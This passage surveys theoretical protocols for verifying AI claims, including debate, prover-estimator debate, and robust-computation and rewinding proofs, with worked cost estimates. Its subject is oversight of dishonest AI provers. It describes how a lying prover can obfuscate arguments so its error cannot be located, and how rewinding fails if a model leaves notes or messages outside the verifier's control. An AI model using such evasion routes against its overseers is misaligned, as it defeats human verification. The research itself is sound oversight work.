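For example, suppose M asks 901 questions and returns the majority answer, and raters say yes to each question with probability 90 percent. O′ has to lower these probabilities by about 40 percentage points to reverse the result, so K is below 3. If raters are almost evenly divided on every question, K is above 20. If M instead returns the parity of 900 answers that are each certain, K is about 900. Adding an error probability of 0.1 percent per answer makes the parity wrong about 42 percent of the time.

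With this condition, the verifier accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false claims with probability at most 2/5, if the prover on the correct side is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap, but reducing the error to 1 percent takes about 130 repetitions.

| | Halving | Pointing to one line | Pointing to one step, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
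| Honest prover's time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Verifier's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) | O(K² + l log T) |
| Verifier's oracle queries | O(1) | O(1) | O(K²) |
| Chance of accepting a true claim | 1 | 1 | at least 3/5 |
| Chance of accepting a false claim | 0 | 0 | at most 2/5 |

For a computation of T steps, K is at most on the order of T. If K is that large, the verifier needs on the order of T² queries, which is more than M makes. The protocol saves queries only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, so it doesn't help with parity.

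### Twenty million ratings

Even for K = 1, the constant in O(K²) is very large. The paper sets d = 150 and has the verifier collect r = 192d² log 100 answers, where log is the natural logarithm:

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

At five minutes per answer, a lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than 800 years to give this many answers. The verifier needs them because it has to detect a difference of 1/600. If A states a probability of 75 percent, the raters' fraction must lie within 0.17 percentage points of that. For a computation of a million steps, the honest provers also draw about 80 million predicted answers per step.

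Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to make the constant small. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, gives the same guarantee with one sixth as many answers, about 3.3 million. That is still far more than developers could collect for one training example. It is also more than the number of queries M makes, unless M makes millions.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a version of the proof for Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It uses different constants and takes its random numbers from outside instead of from the two provers. The paper advises trusting the Lean version's constants when in doubt, so 19.9 million is what the published protocol requires, not a limit on what debate can achieve. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls the theorem fairly simple and the paper a baby step.

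### A trace that people can follow

Both ways of pointing to a step require A to write out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. A model may not work in such steps. It may have learned a shortcut from its training data and be unable to reconstruct the long argument that would convince a person.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, considers a reply that guarantees only a polynomial bound on an argument's length, which can be far too large in practice. The reply relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which says that an ordinary computer can run any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the model's shortcut are both computations, so translating the shortcut into steps that people can judge should make it at most polynomially longer. But the polynomial could be n^100, and if the human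 version is as long as the entire training data, the honest prover cannot write it out, even though its own version is short.

The provers must also predict the judge's answers accurately. Suppose A honestly argues for the correct parity but mispredicts 1 percent of 900 verdicts. Its trace then contains about nine wrong lines, and B can defeat the honest prover by naming any of them. Letting O answer at random covers uncertainty about individual raters, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works when the provers have only an approximate copy of the judge, or when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

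### Splitting a claim into claims nobody can check

One way to avoid a long trace is to expand only the disputed parts of a short one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this with two oracles, H for human judgment and D for the model's own knowledge. Each answers yes, no or "don't know". D agrees with H whenever H answers yes or no, and may also answer yes or no where H answers "don't know". A program that queries only H can compute any of D's answers, but this takes many steps.

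Suppose the model's argument has 1,000 steps, and each query to D takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person. Written out in full for a person, the argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, A writes the short argument, B picks one query to D, A explains only that query, and B picks one step of the explanation for the judge to check. A therefore writes only 2,000 steps. With more levels of recursion, A writes an even smaller fraction of the full argument.

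This fails when A makes claims that neither prover can check. Suppose D answers "don't know" to all 1,000 queries, but A gives a definite answer to each, and exactly one is wrong. B may be certain that the argument contains an error and still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the query A answered wrongly. Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments in debates between people and called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

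The standard example uses a large number N that is the product of two secret primes. A claims that N is prime. Both provers can run a fast test that shows N is not prime. But A divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. To refute this, B has to find an interval that contains a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. B faces the same problem each time A splits an interval further.

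In the doubly-efficient protocol, B can always find an error by running M, but in a recursive debate, B can know that A is wrong without knowing where the error is. The judge cannot side with B just because B claims to be certain, since a dishonest B could claim the same about a correct argument.

The 2024 work was an attempt to let B expose A's false confidence. B picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of A whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. B chose the primes, so it knows the answer and can catch the copy in an error if the copy claims to know too. This requires problems whose solutions are hidden from A and which A cannot distinguish from the real ones.

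Such problems are not always available. In one counterexample, the problem is to find an input to a cryptographic hash function that produces a rare kind of output. B cannot make up a solved instance because finding even one such input is hard. If the problem specifies the exact output, however, B can make up a solved instance by choosing an input and computing its output.

A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could truthfully answer that it does not know the factors. The reply was that the protocol indeed does not work yet. It would need an assumption that the made-up problems are about as hard as the real ones, and nobody knew how to state that assumption in a useful form.

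### Letting the opponent be uncertain

A year later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) stopped requiring B to locate the error. A, the prover, still splits claims into smaller ones. B, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true, and A has to show that B's probabilities are wrong.

1. A states its answer, and B gives a probability for the claim.
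2. A says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. B gives a joint probability distribution for the q subclaims, which determines a new probability for the original claim.
4. A gains if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction A predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. A picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with B's probability for it. At the last level, the judge's answer takes the place of B's new estimate.

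The possible gains and losses grow with each round. A also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger when B's first probability agrees more closely with A's answer.

In the factoring example, suppose A splits the numbers up to the square root of N into ten intervals, and neither prover can tell which one contains the factor. B first assigns probability 0 to the claim that N is prime. It then says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. Each subclaim, that a given interval contains no factor, then has probability 0.9, but the probability that all ten are true is still 0, so B has not contradicted itself.

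A has to pick an interval. Nine times in ten, the interval contains no factor, and B's probability of 0.9 is too low by 0.1. Otherwise it contains the factor, and 0.9 is too high by 0.9. If A cannot tell these cases apart, it gains nothing on average by betting in either direction. After three such rounds, B gives the chosen subclaim a probability of 0.999, and A still cannot expect to gain by betting.

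Brown-Cohen and colleagues generalize this argument. For any strategy of A, there is an estimator whose probabilities A cannot distinguish from the truth on average, and it needs only moderately more computation than A. Their proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever A could still find an error. Nobody could carry out these corrections, because each one uses the true answers, which take too much computation to find. So the theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but training still has to find one.

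### Arguments that tolerate small errors

An honest A also needs protection, because B could give slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims. Each error would be too small to earn A much, but together they could make the original claim look false. The theorem therefore requires A's argument to be ρ-stable, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors depend on each other.

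Suppose eight of twelve studies found a drug effective, and a claim says that most of the twelve did. At least two of the eight must be wrong for the claim to be false. If two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the claim is certainly wrong. This is the worst case, so ρ is 4.

If A is honest and has a ρ-stable argument of depth d whose subclaims it can all answer, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever B does. If A is dishonest, B, the estimator, can limit A's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of inputs A answers correctly. So if A commits to a strategy and B then plays the best reply, A does best by being right on almost all inputs. Developers could also tell from A's average payoff whether training has worked.

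Stability matters only for the honest prover's guarantee. A may lose with a correct but unstable argument, but an unstable argument does not help a dishonest A. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many vague judgments. They also suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a program can check.

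The contract shows how restrictive the requirement is. The claim that all clauses are acceptable splits into one such claim for each half. An error in either half makes the whole claim false, so ρ is 2. A contract with 2,048 clauses has 11 levels, so getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^11 = 2,048 debates. An ordinary recursive debate that picks halves at random would do about as well. Parity has the same problem. For these claims, the protocol in which A writes the whole trace is much better, and a model can easily write out 2,000 predicted verdicts.

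Prover-estimator debate is more efficient when ρ is much smaller than q, the number of subclaims, but the bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q). For the twelve studies, that factor is 2^36, about 69 billion. The result is encouraging about what debate can do in principle, but it does not yet describe a practical training method.

The original 2025 version also defined stability with conditional probabilities, and the main theorem did not follow under that definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim separately.

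### How many bits the judge has to read

The debates described above reduce the number of oracle queries. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a February 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, counts the bits that the verifier reads. The Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function f is the smallest number of bits of the input and the debate transcript that a verifier must read to decide f correctly. The provers have unlimited computing power, and the definition does not limit the length of the transcript.

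The main tool is again to let B name one error. Suppose a circuit with m gates computes f. A writes down the output of every gate, and B names one that is wrong. The verifier reads the gate's number, which takes log m bits (logarithms are base 2), and then the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of log m + 3 bits. The parity of 900 input bits needs 899 gates that each combine two bits, so the verifier reads 13 bits. It must read at least 10, because any function that depends on all n input bits requires at least log n.

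The same method reduces how much the verifier must read in any existing debate. The original verifier is a program that reads the transcript and decides who wins. A writes down every step of this program, B points out an error, and the new verifier checks only that step. If the original verifier has a circuit of polynomial size, the new one needs to read only O(log n) bits.

This leads to the paper's main theorem, that the functions debates can decide when the verifier reads O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an advice string of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Every function decided by such a debate is in PSPACE/poly because a verifier that reads only O(log n) bits can reach only polynomially many positions in the transcript. The provers can skip the rounds the verifier never reads, and the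 advice is a table of polynomial size that describes everything the verifier does.

For a million-bit input, the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires reading about 20 bits if the verifier's circuit is roughly as large as the input, but 43 bits if the circuit has a trillion gates. Their claim that about 20 bits are enough, however complex the problem, is therefore too optimistic. Letting the verifier toss coins doesn't help much, since parity still requires at least log n − 3 bits.

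Better lower bounds would be hard to prove. If some problem in NP required log n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for a specific problem is about 5n gates, and complexity theorists have tried to improve it for decades.

A single request for a verdict can involve many bits. Asking a lawyer to judge a 500-character clause counts as one oracle query, but the clause has 4,000 bits. The theorem about O(log n) bits also requires a circuit for the verifier's whole computation, and the paper lists adding human judgment as an open problem.

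Naming an error still works if the verifier's circuit contains oracle gates. B names a gate, and the verifier reads all the gate's inputs and checks its output with one query. For clauses of 500 characters, the verifier reads 4,000 bits on top of the O(log n), but needs only one verdict. A debate about a hundred rounds of negotiation, with 2,000 verdicts on the final contract, could therefore also end with the lawyer reading a single clause. This assumes that the provers can play the negotiation perfectly, which may take exponential time.

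## 2025 to 2026: Exceptions for robust computations and structured judges

In 2025, the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute derived a rule of thumb from the oracle results: an interactive proof must relativize to matter for AI safety. They reasoned that human judges behave like oracles.

The team called the rule a heuristic and admitted that they had not defined what makes a result nonrelativizing. They added that an application that breaks the rule could be good news, because nonrelativizing techniques are often stronger. Relativizing is also not sufficient, because an oracle that everyone can query models the limits of human judgment but not those of the AI system's own knowledge. The rule applies only when something like a person does the checking.

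This leaves room for theorems about a single prover that restrict only the computations or only the oracles. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen et al., July 2026) proves theorems of each kind.

### The case against relying on an opponent

Chen and colleagues object to three assumptions behind debate: that training gives both models the right incentives, that the models are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last one especially worrying, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when developers do not know whether they can trust any model.

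A single-prover protocol does not need these assumptions, because its soundness does not depend on any model being honest. But no such protocol can save many queries on arbitrary oracle computations, so Chen and colleagues had to restrict either the computation or the oracle.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

A computation that makes ℓ oracle queries is ε-robust if changing at most εℓ of the answers never changes its output. Suppose a review of the research on caffeine and learning makes 10,000 oracle queries about individual studies. If the review is 1 percent robust, its conclusion stays the same when up to 100 of the answers are wrong, no matter which ones.

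The definition has to allow for queries that depend on earlier answers. At each query in turn, we either keep the oracle's answer or replace it, and the computation chooses its next query based on the answers it has received. Only the replacements count towards the limit of εℓ. If the first question is whether the review should cover adults or children, replacing that one answer leads to a different set of studies, which may change the conclusion. If it does, the review is not robust, however many questions follow.

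Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, while Guan and colleagues require it only on the input in question. The difference matters for majority votes, which can be robust on some inputs but not on others. If 7,000 of 10,000 answers are yes, the majority survives 1,999 changes, but if only 5,001 are yes, a single change can remove it.

### Committing to the answers first

For robust computations, Chen and colleagues give an interactive argument, so its guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing time.

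1. The verifier sends the prover a random key for a collision-resistant hash function.
2. The prover runs the computation, lists all ℓ queries with their answers, and sends the root of a hash tree built from this list.
3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol for succinct arguments to show that it knows a list with this root, and that the computation makes the listed queries and accepts when it receives the listed answers.
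4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. The prover reveals the query and answer at each position and proves that they belong to the tree. The verifier puts these queries to the oracle and accepts if every answer matches.

The prover builds the tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one short string, the root, is left. To reveal one of 10,000 entries, it sends the entry and about 14 neighbouring hashes, from which the verifier can recompute the root. The prover could reveal two different entries for the same position only by finding two inputs with the same hash.

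Suppose the claim about the caffeine review is false. Because the review is 1 percent robust, any list that leads it to the false conclusion contains more than 100 wrong answers. A single random check then misses them with probability below 0.99, and 200 checks all miss them with probability at most

0.99^200 ≈ 0.134.

The prover cannot move the wrong answers away from the checked positions, because it sent the root before the verifier picked those positions. Chen and colleagues state their theorem with an error of 1/2, which easily covers the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. With 459 checks, the sampling error falls below 1 percent.

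The number of checks depends only on ε. At five minutes per answer, 200 checks take about 17 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000 questions. A review with ten million questions would also need only 200 checks if it were 1 percent robust.

Step 3 must show that the prover knows a list, because the mere existence of such a list means very little. The root is so short that enormous numbers of lists share it, and some of them probably make the computation accept. Kilian's protocol guarantees that one can extract a list from any prover that convinces the verifier, by running the prover repeatedly from the same point. If the prover later reveals an entry that differs from this list, it has found a collision in the hash function.

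### Keeping the oracle out of the algebra

Kilian's protocol relies on the PCP theorem, which fails relative to a random oracle. The protocol still works here because the statement in step 3 does not involve the oracle. The prover's list supplies an answer for each oracle gate, so these gates become ordinary inputs. The statement then consists of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates plus the calculation of the hash tree. The verifier has the code for both and can turn it into polynomials.

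The hash function therefore has to be a real program. If the protocol treated it as a black box as well, the statement in step 3 would again contain oracle gates.

The actual oracle appears only in step 4, where the verifier queries it on ordinary texts. The proof therefore works for every oracle and satisfies the AI Security Institute's rule, although the oracle still determines which computations are robust.

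This division of labor is most useful when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the review follows references from one study to the next, choosing each one based on the rater's answers so far. A verifier working alone would have to ask the first 4,999 questions to learn what question 5,000 is. In the protocol, the prover's list contains question 5,000, and step 3 shows that it follows from the earlier answers on the list, so the verifier can ask that question without asking the earlier ones.

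### Claims that depend on every answer

The protocol does not help with parity. Changing any one of 900 answers changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so ε must be below 1/900 and 2/ε is more than 1,800, while the verifier could just ask all 900 questions. The protocol also does not help with the claim that a lawyer accepts all 2,000 clauses of a contract, where 2/ε is above 4,000. The general lower bound had already ruled out large savings for both claims.

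Close votes are also a problem, because the verifier usually doesn't know in advance that a vote is close. Suppose 4,990 of 10,000 answers are yes and the prover claims that a majority are yes. It has to change only 11 answers, and 200 random checks will miss all 11 about 80 percent of the time.

The verifier can allow for wrong answers by demanding a wider margin. If the prover's list must contain at least 5,101 yes answers, and at most 100 of the listed answers are wrong, then at least 5,001 answers really are yes. With this margin, the verifier also rejects some true claims about narrow majorities.

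Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but it may not protect against a dishonest prover, which can choose where to lie.

Suppose eleven raters answer each of the 900 parity questions, giving 9,900 answers. Changing six answers to the same question is enough to reverse its majority and therefore the parity. The computation tolerates only five changes, so 2/ε is 3,960. Adding more raters hardly helps, because the prover still only needs to change just over half of the answers to one question, which is about 1/1,800 of the list. Redundancy works only if the computation that uses the majority answers can itself tolerate some wrong ones. Chen and colleagues leave open how to describe the tasks that redundancy can make robust.

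### Proofs against unlimited provers

A second protocol by Chen and colleagues is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. It uses interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input and rejects if the input is far from every acceptable one.

The input to the proof of proximity is the true list of queries and answers. If the claim is false, robustness guarantees that this list differs from every accepting list in more than a fraction ε of its entries, so the verifier would catch the error with a proof of proximity. But the verifier doesn't have the true list, so it has to ask the prover for the entries it wants to read and then check each answer with the oracle. If the queries don't depend on earlier answers, computing them involves no oracle, and the prover can use an ordinary interactive proof to show that the queries are correct.

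If queries do depend on earlier answers, the verifier divides them into d levels, so that each query depends only on answers from lower levels. The prover must give a proof of proximity for each level. But a proof about level 2 shows only that its queries follow from some list close to the true level 1 list. There may be many such lists, and the prover could pick one after seeing the verifier's questions. The prover must therefore first send a checksum for every level, computed with an error-correcting code so that no two lists close to the true one have the same checksum.

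Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the verifier makes d/ε oracle queries and needs time d(εℓD + 1/ε + n), where D is the depth of the circuit and n is the length of the input. Greater robustness doesn't have to make the verifier slower, even though the first term in the brackets grows with ε, because a computation that is 1 percent robust is also 0.01 percent robust and the verifier may use the smaller value. For a million oracle gates in one level and depth 100, ε = 1 percent gives about a million steps and 100 queries. With ε = 0.01 percent, both numbers are on the order of 10,000. When each query takes up a lawyer's time, ε = 1 percent is clearly better because it requires fewer queries.

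### Rewinding a model

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues removed most of this burden by using a feature of AI systems that the usual theory ignores. Developers can save a model's complete state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, with the model having no memory of the first.

In their protocol, the prover writes down a full record of the computation, including the claimed oracle answers, and encodes it so that the encodings of different records differ in many places. The prover does not send the encoding. To read each symbol, the verifier resets the prover to the moment just after it fixed the encoding and asks for that symbol. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the replies behave like a fixed text. Cross-examination in debate uses separate copies of a debater for the same purpose, but this protocol has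 no opponent.

The verifier then recovers the queries and answers at randomly chosen oracle gates and checks them with the oracle. For ε = 1 percent, 180 gates are enough to limit the total error to 1/3. The prover's running time is proportional to the size of the computation. After reading the circuit once, the verifier needs time close to n + 1/ε for each input, plus the length of the output.

Classical protocols get a similar effect from a second prover who cannot communicate with the first. The verifier puts one randomly chosen question to both and rejects if the answers differ. This catches a changed answer much less often than rewinding does. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the rewinding protocol has an error of 1/3, the two-prover version guarantees only an error of at most about 0.993.

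Rewinding requires no cryptography, and its soundness guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this important because AI systems are putting cryptographic assumptions under more pressure. They cite new AI-generated results, still under review, that would give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography if correct. The hash-tree protocol does not use elliptic curves, so this attack would not break it directly.

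Instead of relying on cryptography, the verifier has to control everything the prover can remember. The guarantee fails if a model can leave a note in a file or send a message to another system that the verifier does not rewind. Preventing this seems manageable for a model that runs in isolation, but much harder for one that uses tools or the internet. Copying the state of a large model also takes time, which the theorem does not count.

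### A first experiment

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on the handwritten digits used in *AI safety via debate*. The oracle is a classifier that guesses the digit from six bright pixels. The computation queries it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs whether more than half of the guesses agree with a proposed digit.

Across 50 images, the computations made between 256 and about 67 million queries. The verifier made a median of 74 to 80 queries at every size, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. It was slower than running the computation directly when the computation made fewer than about seven million queries, but at the largest size it took 12 percent as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation, partly because looking up an answer in a table was very fast.

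The small number of queries depends on the computations being very robust. In the median case, about 30 percent of the answers could change without affecting the output. If only 1 percent could change, achieving the same chance of error would take about 2,800 queries, or 236 hours of a lawyer's time.

Guan and colleagues selected images whose 256-query computations were at least 12.5 percent robust, so the experiment does not show how common robustness is. They also point out that a verifier could estimate a majority like this without a prover by sampling about as many answers itself. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and uses the expected resources, but it does not test a task that needs a prover.

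### One query to a low-degree judge

For the other exception, Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that everyone can query at any field point. They place no limit on how sensitive the computation is.

1. The prover runs the computation and finds a polynomial G for which G(1), G(2) and so on are its queries. It also computes F, where F(z) is the oracle's value at G(z) for every z.
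2. The prover commits to F and G with a scheme that later lets it prove their values at individual points.
3. With Kilian's protocol, it shows that the computation accepts if the queries come from G and the answers come from F.
4. The verifier picks a random field element u, obtains G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle whether its value at G(u) is F(u).

One query is enough for the same reason as in the earlier construction for low-degree random oracles. Here the oracle does not have to be random, because the verifier picks u itself.

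The formal definition causes a problem for judges who answer yes or no. It represents every possible text by a single field element and the oracle by a polynomial in one variable. A nonconstant polynomial of degree d takes each of the values 0 and 1 at no more than d points. If it answers 0 or 1 on all 2^m texts of m bits, its degree must therefore be at least 2^(m−1), which is 524,288 for texts of only twenty bits. Taken literally, the definition excludes every yes-or-no judge except those who give every text the same answer.

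The protocol makes more sense if a text has one coordinate per bit, as in the multilinear extension, and G traces a curve through these coordinates. The paper's introduction describes databases this way. With a million queries, texts of 1,000 bits and a field of 2^128 elements, a wrong F would pass the check with probability below 10^−29.

The assumption about field points is harder to satisfy. Chen and colleagues note that any database has a low-degree extension, but answering the verifier's one query then requires a calculation over the whole database. The database's owner could do this calculation, but the verifier would then have to trust the owner. A lawyer cannot do it, so this protocol does not apply to human judgment, at least in its current form.

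The table compares the four protocols for a yes-or-no output and a fixed chance of error. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and query length.

| Protocol | Soundness holds against | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree with spot checks | Provers with limited computing time | 1/ε | n + 1/ε | Robust computation |
| Proofs of proximity | Every prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Robust computation |
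| Rewinding | Every prover the verifier can fully rewind | 1/ε | n + 1/ε, after reading the circuit once | Robust computation |
| Low-degree judge | Provers with limited computing time | 1 | n | Oracle that answers at field points |

### Are tasks for human judges robust?

Robustness is a property of the computation that uses the answers, so a reliable lawyer does not make a task robust. Chen and colleagues argue that such tasks should be robust because people make mistakes, and an output that a few mistakes can reverse means little.

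This argument has some merit. If a lawyer wrongly rejects 1 percent of good clauses, a perfect contract with 2,000 clauses gets about twenty objections, so the rule that every clause must pass is already unreliable. But many safety questions depend on every part being acceptable. Developers may want to know that a program has no backdoor, or that no step of a plan is dangerous. A claim that tolerates 1 percent of bad steps would be easier to verify but much less useful. For the strict claims, an opponent who can point to the bad step remains far more efficient.

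The protocols also don't tolerate mistakes by an honest prover. The verifier rejects after a single mismatch, so a model that predicts 99 percent of a lawyer's verdicts correctly passes 200 random checks only about 13 percent of the time.

A more tolerant rule could help if the computation is more robust. Suppose it is 5 percent robust and the verifier allows up to five mismatches in 200 checks. The honest prover then passes about 98 percent of the time. A prover making a false claim must get more than 5 percent of the answers wrong, so it passes at most about 6 percent of the time. The published theorems do not cover this version, but it shows that some of the robustness is needed to tolerate ordinary prediction errors.

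Like doubly-efficient debate, these protocols take the judge's answers as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead studies people who carry out the checks themselves and may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs a check incorrectly. Both rates have to be supplied for each application.

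Debate with randomly varying answers has its own stability requirement, the K-Lipschitz condition, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also uses. The K-Lipschitz condition limits the effect of small shifts in the probabilities of many answers, whereas ε-robustness limits the effect of reversing a few answers.

Chen and colleagues call for future experiments, especially on which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether the protocols can run efficiently. The digit experiment partly answers the question about efficiency. Chen and colleagues also ask how to verify tasks that nobody can describe as a procedure. All of the protocols above start from a written computation that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, but no such description exists for many tasks people want AI systems to do.

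### Judges with known code

The AI Security Institute's rule does not apply when the judge is a program that the verifier can inspect. An example is a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human ratings to score outputs automatically. If its weights are public, anyone can write it as a circuit of ordinary gates and turn that circuit into polynomials. Sumcheck, the PCP theorem and Kilian's protocol then apply, even if the computation is not robust. A single prover can show that the reward model accepts all 2,000 clauses of a contract, and the verifier never has to run the model.

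Such a proof still covers only the reward model's verdicts, not the lawyer's. Public weights can make this limitation more serious, because they let a dishonest prover search for clauses that the model wrongly accepts.

For robust computations, spot checks can test whether the reward model's verdicts can replace the lawyer's. The prover fills its list with the model's verdicts, and the lawyer rates a random sample of the queries on the list. If the model and the lawyer disagree on at most a fraction ε of the whole list, the conclusion is the same as if the lawyer had answered every query. This is the hash-tree protocol with the reward model supplying the answers. The sample has to come from this particular computation, because the model may agree with the lawyer on typical contracts but not on a contract that a prover designed to exploit the model.

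Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum used known verifiers in another way when they introduced self-proving models in 2024. A self-proving model proves its answers to a verification program through an interactive proof. According to Chen and colleagues, soundness has its usual meaning, so the verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability, whatever the model does. Completeness is weaker and only concerns how often the model succeeds on inputs from a given distribution, so a poorly trained model may fail to prove correct answers.

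Self-proving models are designed for problems that already have interactive proofs. Training teaches a model to play the honest prover but does not supply a proof system for a lawyer's opinion.

Existing proof systems can be fast when the code is known. Guan and colleagues tested Flock, a 2026 system for proving many evaluations of a known circuit at once. On one processor core, Flock took about 20 seconds to prove roughly a million steps of the hash function BLAKE3. Replacing its cryptographic commitments with rewinding reduced this to about 11 seconds. Part of the gain came from a lower security setting, which is reasonable because a prover that the verifier can rewind gets only one attempt per run and cannot keep trying in private. The classifier in the digit experiment also has known weights, so a prover could have proved its answers the same way. Guan and colleagues treated it as a black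 box to stand in for judges whose code nobody has.
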